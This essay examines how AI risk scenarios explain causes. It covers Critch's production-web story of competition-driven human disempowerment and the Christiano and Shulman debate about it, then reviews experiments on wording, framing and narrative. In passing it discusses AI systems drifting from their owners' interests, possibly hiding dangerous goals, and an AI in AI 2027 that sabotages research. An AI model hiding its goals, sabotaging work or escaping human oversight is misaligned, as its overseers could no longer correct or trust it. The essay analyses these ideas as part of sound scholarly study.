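Critch's sentence about competitive pressure skips the rows between the first and the last. It is convincing because those rows are easy to fill in. They also show where somebody could intervene. For example, a long-term agreement with the customer might reassure a manager who expects to lose a contract, and a law could forbid the software from dismissing staff.

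Mäki (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, criticises Jackson and Pettit for overlooking explanations that trace a causal process through individuals. Their flask example offers only two explanations, the temperature or a few molecules. Coleman's diagram connects the social and individual levels, and a scenario can do the same by following one typical manager and then describing how thousands of similar decisions combine.

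Later in the production web, though, there are no managers left. Readers can fill in the middle rows because they know roughly how people behave when they might lose their jobs. They don't know how an automated chief executive would behave, so the writer has to explain what it is trying to do.

### Why the shareholders lose

Paul Christiano asked for this explanation in the comments under Critch's post. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that they tried to do what the shareholders wanted. Competition might force a company to produce and save a lot, but that doesn't determine how the proceeds are used. An aligned firm could automate completely, trade at full speed and still pay its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, it could buy those too. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't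 just explain the danger to the board.

Critch answered that the board would already have told its automated chief executive to check in less often. At first the two meet regularly, which keeps the system close to what the directors want but slows the company down. The directors therefore let the system make more and more decisions without a meeting, even after it warns that those decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards cannot agree to do so. Critch called this a bargaining failure and conceded that the story should have said so more clearly.

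Invented profits, in millions of dollars a year, show how this could happen with two companies:

| | The rival keeps its meetings | The rival drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| **The company keeps its meetings** | 10 | 3 |
| **The company drops its meetings** | 12 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by dropping the meetings. The rival faces the same figures, so both drop them and earn 6 million each, when keeping them would have earned each 10 million. This reasoning fills in the middle rows of Coleman's diagram. It also lets us define competitive pressure exactly, as the amount a company gains by dropping the meetings, which here is 2 or 3 million depending on what the rival does.

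Christiano objected that a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He thought Critch had described a failure to align AI and blamed it on competition. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that the systems would be aligned well enough for each board to keep using them but not well enough for humanity to survive.

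They also disagreed about how strong the pressure is. Christiano imagined an economy that saves 99% of its income and an owner who saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, this owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the remaining share is:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

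The loss is then nearer a third, which strengthens Christiano's point. An owner would lose very little competitively by looking after humans, even over an enormous amount of growth.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny but expected a larger disadvantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group that cares only about efficiency becomes more influential, and the group's automated companies help that culture pull ahead. The other culture copies them to keep up. Simple goals such as higher production would spread this way because they are easier to agree on than complicated human ones. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He pointed out that American and Chinese manufacturers wouldn't give each other their best methods, since a company that did so would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might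 charge each other less if both gained. That is plausible, but human-run companies could make the same deal.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would let any of this happen. The United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's output, and such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about the danger, their leaders would have strong reason to agree on limits. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century.

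Christiano's objection weakens the story more than it weakens the idea that a process can be a cause. Two boards can be caught in a bad bargain without any villain, as the profits in the table show. The bargain explains why the boards exercise less control, but explaining why the AI systems would let their owners die requires a further assumption about those systems. Critch and Christiano ended up agreeing that alignment and cooperation both matter, but disagreeing about which more researchers should work on.

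### Resistance

Shulman's governments might step in, and ordinary people might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this resistance. His main targets are *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. He argues that both contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. Neither includes feedback in which a loss provokes people to reverse it, so in both scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

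The missing steps are again in the middle of Coleman's diagram, where people interpret what is happening to them and then organise. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Expectations of very advanced AI could likewise become powerful enough to redirect AI development before that AI arrives, or even if it never does. He calls such a break a social singularity.

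Jedlička has many historical examples of resistance to draw on. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike in part over AI. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better at organising than earlier workers were, because many are highly skilled. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, to oppose them.

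Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and reply that they might not, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The paper also argues that AI weakens several kinds of corrective feedback, including strikes, boycotts, votes and protests. A union has less leverage when an employer can replace its members with software. Revolution has been a last resort, but a government with good enough AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Jedlička acknowledges this passage but considers it peripheral.

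His claim that the feedback runs in only one direction is therefore too strong. His objection is better framed as one about timing. People might revolt when office workers first lose their jobs in large numbers, and at that point most police officers and soldiers could still be human and able to refuse orders. The reply works only if governments automate their security forces before the revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that this would happen first. *A History of the Future* at least gives a date for the end of the threat of rebellion, the mid-2030s.

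They also reply that people who resist AI will lose out to people who don't. This describes companies well, and perhaps countries, but it fits voters and rioters less well because they don't have to make a profit. A country that limits AI could still fall behind its neighbours, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that restrictions would need international coordination. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ, but this doesn't protect the slower ones from competition.

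The historical cases show that new machines often provoke resistance, but they are much weaker evidence that resistance changes the outcome. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. A writer could include a revolt and still end with disempowerment, but would have to explain why the revolt failed.

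### Stories about whole societies

A long decline can be a story even without a revolt. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur argued in *Time and Narrative* that histories of whole societies still contain something like characters. His main example was Fernand Braudel's history of the Mediterranean in the 16th century, which spends hundreds of pages on mountains, climate and trade routes and treats kings and battles as surface events. Ricoeur still found a plot in it, the decline of the Mediterranean as the centre of the world. In his terms, the sea and its empires are "quasi-characters". A historian can treat a nation or a civilisation as something that rises, suffers and declines because real people belong to it and participate in it.

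"Humanity" in *Gradual Disempowerment* is a quasi-character in this sense, and so is the "we" at the end of the production web story. The production web itself is a stranger case because, once software has replaced the staff, hardly any people belong to it, so a reader can't trace its actions to anybody's experience.

Noël Carroll's essay *On the Narrative Connection* (2001) sets out what makes a list of events a narrative. The events need a clear order in time and at least one subject in common, and the earlier ones must contribute causally to the later ones. The subject doesn't have to be a person. An earlier event contributes causally if it is a necessary part of one set of conditions that produced the later event, even if it didn't make that event inevitable and other conditions could also have produced it. Critch's story can therefore meet Carroll's standard even though Critch's other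 versions reach the same ending by different routes. A dashboard of dated figures doesn't meet the standard unless the writer adds the causes.

A story can also seem to explain more than it does. In *Narrative Explanation* (2003), the philosopher J. David Velleman discussed an example from Aristotle. A man murders Mitys and is later killed when a statue of Mitys falls on him. The murder didn't cause the fall, yet the two events make a satisfying story. Velleman concluded that a story is defined by how it arouses and then resolves an emotion. People who know how to feel about the ending may believe they also understand why it happened.

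*AI 2027* benefits from this, since its committee's vote ends months of suspense. But a story of slow decline has an emotional shape too. The production web story moves from excitement to unease and then to grief, and the generous retirement packages near the start seem cruel by the end. A reader may come away feeling that the story could only have ended this way, but that feeling is not evidence that competition caused the extinction.

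### Making choices look inevitable

Some critics consider this sense of inevitability harmful in itself. "Firms automated" makes automation sound like a natural process, while "the directors voted to automate" reminds readers that the directors could have voted against it. If a text doesn't show anyone making a choice, readers may conclude that there was none, and the people who did choose may escape scrutiny.

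The closest textual study, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), compares three manifestos with very different politics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen celebrates faster technological progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on existing injustice. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each manifesto presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which for MIRI is a global "off switch". They argue that this framing makes policy makers consider fewer options.

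Their evidence supports only part of the objection. They read one text from each camp, and they acknowledge that they didn't establish how such ideas reach policy makers. The manifestos also contain plenty of actors. Andreessen's is full of heroic entrepreneurs, so a writer can evidently name many people and still make the future look fixed. Wording without actors may add to the effect, but comparing these three texts can't isolate its contribution.

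Jedlička borrows a useful image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Critch could answer that the managers in his scenario are free to refuse the technology, but that their companies will then close. It would also be misleading to present each manager's decision as a real chance to save humanity. An honest scenario would show how little each manager can change alone and who could change the situation they all face.

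Forecasts can also affect the situation they describe. A manager who reads that every rival is certain to automate has a reason to do it first, which helps make the forecast true. But if enough voters read the same forecast and demand a law, it could turn out to be false. So leaving the possibility of a law out of a scenario may affect what happens, because some readers may be in a position to pass one.

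### Removing a company, then removing the pressure

The best single company to remove in a counterfactual test of the production web is the one that develops the engineering assistant, which can upgrade the management software. The story mentions only one such company, but its competitors have similar software and the same reasons to build an assistant, so one of them would probably do it later. Humans would still die out, perhaps after a delay of months or years.

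This result depends on having many capable companies, as with the molecules in the flask. The result doesn't clear the company of responsibility. If ten people shoot a prisoner at the same moment, the prisoner would have died even if any one of them had not fired, but each still took part in the killing. The delay could also matter if a government used it to act.

The competitive pressure is harder to remove, because a writer has to specify what would replace it. Suppose governments fine any company $4 million a year for dropping its board's meetings with the automated chief executive. With the profits invented earlier, a company whose rival keeps the meetings now earns $8 million by dropping them, down from $12 million, and $10 million by keeping them. If the rival drops them, the company earns $2 million by doing the same and $3 million by keeping them. Both companies therefore keep their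 meetings, though neither has become more virtuous. With a fine of only $1 million, both would still drop them.

If the meetings are enough to keep the systems in line, humans survive, and the pressure passes a test that the single company failed. If the systems had dangerous goals from the start and hid them, the meetings might achieve little, and even a monopoly could end in the same disaster. Competition is a cause of the extinction in Critch's story, but only together with AI systems that drift away from their owners' interests when nobody checks them.

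The test also returns attention to people, because somebody has to impose the fine. In Critch's third version, countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't, so they face much the same choice as the two companies. Changing that choice would take an agreement among the governments of the largest economies, a group small enough for a scenario to name.

The timing of an intervention also matters. A fine works while companies still need courts, banks and customers that a government can reach. Once the web of companies can supply and defend itself, they can ignore the fine, and removing the competition between them might not save anyone.

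## Experiments on wording and perceived causes

Even when a writer attributes an outcome to competition between companies, readers may blame a chief executive, the government or bad luck. Researchers have tested how a text's wording affects what readers think caused the events it describes. Most used short texts about share prices, accidents or inflation, so applying their results to a fifty-page AI scenario requires some care.

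### When an index climbs

Financial news often uses agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", which describe a number as if it had a will of its own. Object metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq was pushed higher", describe the number as something that outside forces move. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) tested whether the choice of metaphor changes what people expect to happen next.

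Sixty-four Cornell undergraduates reviewed the Nasdaq's movements on six days, three rising and three falling. Some saw charts, and others saw tables with the same prices at 15-minute intervals. A television commentator's description of each day used agent metaphors, object metaphors or plain wording. The students then forecast the next day's close on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change.

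Students who expect trends to continue will give higher forecasts after a rising day than after a falling one. With charts and agent wording, the average forecasts were 4.73 and 3.22, a gap of 1.51. The other gaps were smaller:

| Commentator's wording | Gap with charts | Gap with tables |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.93 |

One day's movement in the stock market barely predicts the next day's, so the students had no good reason to expect any gap. Agent wording widened it significantly when they saw charts, but the difference between wordings wasn't significant when they saw tables. Morris and colleagues think a line on a chart looks like the path of something alive, which makes the metaphor easier to take literally. But their direct test of whether wording affected the students' own forecasts more with charts than with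 tables wasn't significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that metaphors affect forecasts than that charts strengthen the effect.

The paper reports 64 participants but 104 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Its main analysis compares four groups, so 64 participants should give 60 degrees of freedom, and 104 would require 108 participants. One of the figures may be a mistake, and until someone explains the mismatch, the result deserves less confidence than its significance tests suggest.

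The students also guessed what the commentator expected, and these guesses statistically accounted for the effect of agent wording on their own forecasts. The wording may have worked mainly as a hint about the commentator's opinion. In a scenario, the commentator is the author, who decides what happens next. A reader who takes "AI's share of output climbed" as a sign that the share will keep rising is probably right about the story but may still be wrong about the real world.

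To find out when commentators use agent metaphors, Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of three share indices from a CNBC evening programme in the first half of 2000. They classed 569 as agent metaphors, 433 as object metaphors and 452 as plain. The share of agent metaphors tended to be larger when an index had gained more that day (a correlation of 0.27), and the share of object metaphors tended to be smaller (−0.33). Both correlations are modest, but the pattern appeared again in 774 descriptions from the following winter, after the market had fallen. The most common verbs were "jumped" and "climbed" on steadily rising days, and "fell" and "tumbled" on steadily falling days.

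Commentators might simply prefer to credit good news to the market's own efforts. To test this, the researchers asked 70 Stanford students to describe charts aloud. Some students believed the line showed the Nasdaq, and others believed it showed an energy index whose rise meant shortages and blackouts. Both groups used more agentic language for rising lines, especially those that rose steadily.

AI scenarios often include steadily rising trends, such as growth in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can finish. If the pattern holds outside finance, writers will tend to describe these trends as climbing or leaping, even when they dread the result. They may also describe two halves of one statistic differently. If AI's share of income goes from 40% to 60%, the human share goes from 60% to 40%, but a writer may say that AI's share "climbs" while the human share "slides". Readers could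 then see AI as active and humans as passive, although the figures are equally consistent with managers choosing to automate.

However, participants in these experiments read no more than a short comment on a day's trading. Some AI trends have also lasted for years, so expecting one to continue may be sensible, but the verb used to describe it isn't evidence that it will.

### She ignited the napkin

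Agentive wording, unlike an agent metaphor, makes somebody who really acted the subject of the verb, as in "Halden cut the price". "The price fell" describes the same event without mentioning Halden. *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) tested this difference with an accident in a restaurant.

In one experiment, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs Smith who stands up after dinner and starts a fire that causes $1,500 of damage. One version said that she "had ignited the napkin", and the other that the napkin "had ignited". Both used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read that she had ignited the napkin rated her blame at 4.83 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also wanted her to pay more, $935 compared with $689.

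In a second experiment, 179 students read a review panel's verdict on how much she was to blame. The verdict strongly affected how much they thought she should pay, but at any given level of blame, students who read the agentive account still thought she should pay more, by $153 on average.

The researchers then used an event that nearly everyone knew, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which part of Janet Jackson's costume came off while she danced with Justin Timberlake. The 589 participants read either that he tore the costume or that it tore, and many also watched the video. Participants who read the agentive version, in which he tore it, gave Timberlake 39% of the blame rather than 30% and set an average fine about $30,800 higher. The effect was about as large among people who had watched the video.

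The non-agentive account also raised the share of blame that people gave to chance, from 34% to 43%. Some readers of system-level scenarios that feature no individuals may likewise decide that nobody could have prevented the outcome, rather than blame competition or bad incentives as the writer may hope. However, the survey offered only Timberlake, Jackson and chance, so people who blamed the show's organisers could not say so.

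The effect has replicated fairly well in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both restaurant experiments with a large American sample and got the original results. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found the effect among American undergraduates. In Croatian, however, Tonković and colleagues found only a small effect on blame and none on financial liability.

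Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje*, a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, tested 13 new accidents on 462 Croatian speakers to see how widely the effect applies beyond one story about a napkin. Agentive wording significantly affected blame in four of the accidents and punishment in none. At least in Croatian, a writer can't assume that changing a verb will change what readers think of a particular event.

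The experiments also give readers more information than a system-level scenario does. Both versions mention Mrs Smith, so readers of the non-agentive one can still work out what she did. The market version of the insurance story leaves out Halden altogether, so readers can't blame the company. This loss of information could well matter more than the grammar.

Readers who assign more blame don't always understand the causes better, either. American Forest Service guidance on reporting the causes of wildfires recommended active verbs throughout. Posavec describes a 2020 critique in which Vesel warned that this could lead readers to blame the people at the scene and overlook the wider circumstances. Readers of the lab version of the insurance story might likewise blame Halden's chief executive and miss the wider causes.

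### One family or a poverty rate

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared episodic framing, which presents an issue through single cases, with thematic framing, which presents it through general conditions and trends. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family through a winter, while a thematic one might explain changes in the poverty rate and welfare spending. Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* covers television news about crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales.

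As Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise the experiments, viewers of thematic reports held society responsible, pointing to failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy. Viewers of episodic reports about poor people were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their poverty. Iyengar (1996) argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's reliance on single cases hides the connection between national problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

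This is the most encouraging result for system-level scenarios, which are mostly thematic. It suggests that readers of a well-explained account of unemployment may look to governments and economic conditions, and a remedy for a system-wide problem would probably have to come from there.

It seems to conflict with the napkin experiments, in which leaving out the agent reduced blame. But a text can cover general conditions and still say who acted. The insurance story shows the four combinations:

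| | Says who acted | Leaves out who acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Episodic** | An insurer dismissed Ruth Keller, a claims handler | Ruth Keller's job disappeared |
| **Thematic** | Insurers dismissed 38,000 claims handlers | 38,000 claims-handling jobs disappeared |

A system-level scenario can use the sentence about insurers throughout without adding a main character. The sentence about Keller's job may be the riskiest choice. It shows someone suffering but no one making decisions, so readers might conclude that she should have learned a more useful trade.

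The product manager who ends up driving for Uber creates a similar risk in Citrini's memo. *AI 2027* is episodic too, but its main characters run companies and governments. Iyengar's poverty result concerns people harmed by a problem, so it gives little reason to expect readers to excuse the decision-makers in a scenario.

The result for poverty may not hold for mass unemployment caused by AI, because readers might blame technology or employers however a writer presented it. Long scenarios also mix the two frames, moving from a family to a statistic and back within a page. Comparing two news reports can't show which frame influences readers more by the end of a long scenario, or how much that depends on which passages they remember.

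### Drawing an explanation as a graph

Ratings of blame measure whom readers hold responsible but not how they think the outcome came about. To measure the latter, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, asked people to explain in their own words which factors had caused the surge in American inflation in 2021 and 2022, while it was happening. Trained assistants then turned each answer into a graph, with a point for every factor and an arrow from each cause to its effect.

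If someone blames only the pandemic for raising prices, their graph has two points and one arrow. The graph grows to four points and four arrows if they think the pandemic disrupted supply chains and also kept people from working, and that both raised prices. When one assistant recorded an arrow between two factors, a second assistant working independently recorded the same arrow 77% of the time.

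In November 2021 the researchers compared about 1,000 households with 111 academic economists:

| | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Factors in the average graph, including inflation | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Arrows in the average graph | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Mention loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
| Blame government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Blame price gouging | 8% | 0% |

Many households blamed someone for inflation, even though it is a clear example of a system-level event. Some had a mechanism in mind, such as wasteful spending, while others blamed politicians but couldn't say how they had affected prices. Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely than Democrats to blame government mismanagement, while Democrats talked more about corporate greed. If a scenario leaves out the people responsible, different readers may therefore blame different culprits.

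According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), most households expect a rise in interest rates to increase inflation, because companies would pass on their borrowing costs. Most experts expect the opposite, because people would spend less. A voter who shares the households' view has reason to oppose raising rates to reduce inflation. Someone who misunderstands why AI put people out of work could likewise support a policy that makes things worse.

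Andre and colleagues also ran experiments in which they gave participants an explanation for inflation. One group read that inflation came from pent-up demand, as people spent what they had saved during lockdowns. This group's forecasts of inflation over the next year were 0.7 percentage points lower than those of people who read no explanation. Most of the difference remained a day later. An explanation based on the energy crisis had almost no effect, perhaps because people were already thinking about that crisis.

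The experiment most relevant to scenario writers had 997 participants. Half read that government spending had caused the inflation, and half read that the energy crisis had. Each person then saw one of two expert forecasts, either that government spending would rise by 6% or that it would fall by 4%. Among people who had read the spending explanation, the higher forecast raised expected inflation by 1.8 percentage points. Among those who had read the energy explanation, the increase was only 0.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

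So people interpreted the same figure differently depending on the cause they had just read about. The headlines in Citrini's memo likewise depend on the explanations around them, since on their own they would fit an ordinary recession. This is a good reason to explain a mechanism before presenting a dashboard, but a wrong explanation would make later figures seem to confirm it.

The graphs themselves could be used to test scenarios. Researchers could draw the causal links in a scenario, ask readers why it ended as it did, and draw their answers too. Andre and colleagues measure how far apart two graphs are with this formula:

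distance = 1 − (arrows in both graphs ÷ arrows in at least one graph)

The distance is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs with no arrow in common. Suppose a scenario has four arrows: better AI → layoffs in 2026 → lower spending → more layoffs in 2027 → unpaid mortgages. A reader remembers the first two arrows and adds one from corporate greed to layoffs. The graphs share two of their five distinct arrows, so the distance is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Comparing the distances for an agent-centred and a system-level version of the same events would directly test which version conveys the causes better.

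The example gives the layoffs of 2026 and 2027 separate points because graphs of this type can't contain loops. This limit hardly mattered for inflation, since almost no household described a loop, but it matters a great deal for system-level scenarios, many of which depend on one, as Citrini's does. If people rarely think of loops when they explain real events, readers may remember a simple chain and miss why the crisis feeds itself. However, the households were explaining something they had lived through, and readers might be more likely to remember a loop that a text describes clearly.

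### Texts about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested wording in texts about AI itself. Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or characteristics to nonhuman things. Critics worry that it makes people overestimate AI systems or blame the software for what its makers did.

The researchers edited published articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. The articles were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and about recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, a set of unedited articles about catastrophic risks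 from AI.

Of 900 people recruited in the United States between January and May 2026, 815 passed a reading test and counted in the analysis:

| Packet | Readers |
|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 |
| Language models, non-anthropomorphic | 162 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 |
| Recommendation systems, non-anthropomorphic | 190 |
| Doomsday | 97 |

Before and after reading, all participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The answers produced 13 measures, which the researchers analysed with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording made no difference as under the rival hypothesis.

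When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on one measure, how well AI would compare with human teachers. They caution that there could still be a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading.

The recommendation articles come closest to testing whether it matters if a sentence's subject is a system or a company. In the anthropomorphic version, the systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the other, companies used the systems to influence people. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions in how much responsibility readers assigned to developers or to the AI.

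This is consistent with the napkin experiments, because people who read about Mrs Smith judged the event they had just read about, while Hou's participants judged new cases, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. Wording might affect how people understand one story without changing their general views about who is responsible for AI, and a scenario's author may care about both.

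Readers of the Doomsday packet became much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also became less confident in safety testing, though the questions about it differed before and after reading, which may explain some of the change. The result on loss of control, a central theme of many AI scenarios, was inconclusive. The evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility readers assigned to users and developers.

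These packets were seven to eight pages long, closer to the length of a scenario than a comment on the Nasdaq is, but they were explanatory articles without a plot. The researchers deliberately changed the wording without changing the content. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has hidden goals and sabotages research, and removing those would change the plot as well as the wording. The experiment therefore suggests that a writer can replace "the model thinks" with "the model computes" without much effect on readers' opinions, but it does not show what happens when an AI system becomes a character.

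## Experiments on statistics, stories and perceived risk

Experiments that compare numbers with stories measure four outcomes: recall (what readers can still report later), worry (how serious or close the danger feels), accuracy (how well readers' probability estimates fit the evidence), and support for action (which policies readers favour and what they will do themselves). A reader who fully understands a scenario's causes may still forget them by the next day, or remember them but misjudge how likely the danger is.

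A text can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a reader might finish Citrini's memo, remember the product manager who drives for Uber, worry about mortgages, greatly overestimate the chance of such a crisis, and never write to a member of Congress.

### What is left after a day

The best evidence on recall comes from an experiment in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022). For each of three imaginary products, 985 people guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

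Participants then read a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another product, they read a story, a single randomly chosen review with six or seven sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin goes to a restaurant where the fish looks stale and the waiter is rude. They learned nothing more about the third product. Participants guessed immediately and again a day later, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30.

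| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in the guess, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

The published article *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports that statistics changed people's beliefs slightly more than stories did at first, but a day later the effect of stories was more than twice as large. By then, the effect of statistics had faded by 73% and the effect of stories by 32%. Only 7% of participants could still give the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details of the story without a prompt.

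Forgetting the statistics also made people less accurate. If a product has many reviews, the best guess after seeing a few of them is:

(positive reviews seen + 1) ÷ (reviews seen + 2)

Four positive reviews out of 13 justify a guess of 5/15, or one third, and Justin's one bad review justifies nearly the same guess. After a day, the guesses of people who had read statistics had moved most of the way back to 50%.

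The stories preserved accuracy only because the researchers had picked the reviews at random. An author chooses an AI scenario, perhaps because it is dramatic, rather than drawing it at random from all possible futures, and readers would remember a misleading story just as well.

Graeber and his co-authors explain the gap mainly by interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. The gap grew when they raised the number of products from one to three and then to six. Stories also lost some of their advantage when they resembled each other. When people who read a statistic also imagined a typical review, the statistic's effect was no larger at first but faded less.

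By this account, a dashboard is hard to remember. The British government's five futures have six scores each, or thirty numbers between 1 and 5. A writer could give an important number a distinctive detail, as Citrini does when a purchasing manager gets a 30% discount by mentioning OpenAI. But a system-level scenario also contains a chain of causes. Readers may remember "layoffs cut spending, which caused more layoffs" much better than "4 of 13", though the experiment included no text of that kind.

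### Stories against arguments

Stories have a smaller advantage in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments, nearly all about health, that compared one story with one non-narrative message. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at later tests, about two months afterwards on average. A difference of 0.14 puts the average story reader at roughly the 56th percentile of people who read the other message.

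The narratives' lead appeared in attitudes and intentions, and later in behaviour, but beliefs did not differ significantly. The lead also did not grow significantly over time, although the experiment on reviews might suggest it would. This is probably because the non-narrative messages included brochures and reasoned arguments. A well-explained system-level scenario is more like a brochure than a bare statistic, so its disadvantage relative to a narrative may be small.

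*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised both perceived risk and intentions. The three analyses differ on attitudes, but in all three, stories strengthened people's intentions to act.

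Research on radon shows that numbers can motivate people too. Radon is a radioactive gas that collects indoors and is the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking. In *Facing the facts*, Apers, Vandebosch and Perko (2025) gave 383 people a story about radon, a statistical text or neither, and found that the story affected both perceived risk and the intention to test a home. But in *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, maps with figures such as "1 in 5 homes" worked better than maps that only described a home as at high risk. The best map made 72% more people willing to test than the official Irish map.

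The map shows a figure for the reader's own neighbourhood, and the reader can order a radon test. A national unemployment rate of 10.2% has neither advantage. A scenario could give rates for particular occupations, which would be closer to the reader's own situation, but most readers would still have no equivalent test.

### A gas that invades

Wording can also make a risk feel worse without adding information. In *Giving Radon Gas Life Through Language*, Dragojevic, Bell and McGlone (2014) tested three descriptions of radon on 843 people. The first made humans the agents, as in "people contract" a disease. The second described the gas as "seeping", which a gas can literally do, and the third described it as "invading", which implies a purpose.

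People who read that radon was "invading" considered it a more severe threat than the other readers did. "Seeping" didn't make it seem more severe than wording with human agents did, so the effect depended on suggesting that the gas had a mind, not just that it moved. If this holds for AI, "AI is invading the professions" would worry readers more than "AI is spreading through the professions", although neither sentence describes what employers are doing.

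The effect doesn't always run in the same direction. UC Davis' *Language shapes perception* describes a study of colon cancer in which people felt more susceptible after reading "I developed cancer" than after "Cancer developed in me". The radon result concerns how bad people think the threat is, and the cancer result concerns how likely they think they are to suffer from it. Both are part of worry, but neither shows whether the wording brought people's estimates closer to the true risk.

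### More detail, less likelihood

Detail helps readers remember a story but can make them less accurate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People often judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. That is impossible, because:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

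The last term can't be more than 1, so adding an event never raises the probability.

In one experiment, a group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, though any flood caused by a Californian earthquake would also be a flood in North America. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. They gave a higher chance to a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland.

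The earthquake makes the flood easier to believe because it supplies a cause. Naming causes and tracing mechanisms makes a scenario clearer, but may also make it seem more likely than it is. This applies to system-level scenarios as much as to *AI 2027*. Suppose that Citrini's crisis needs five things to happen: AI undercuts software companies, layoffs spread, spending falls, loans default and Congress does too little. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds each step plausible could easily put the overall chance much higher.

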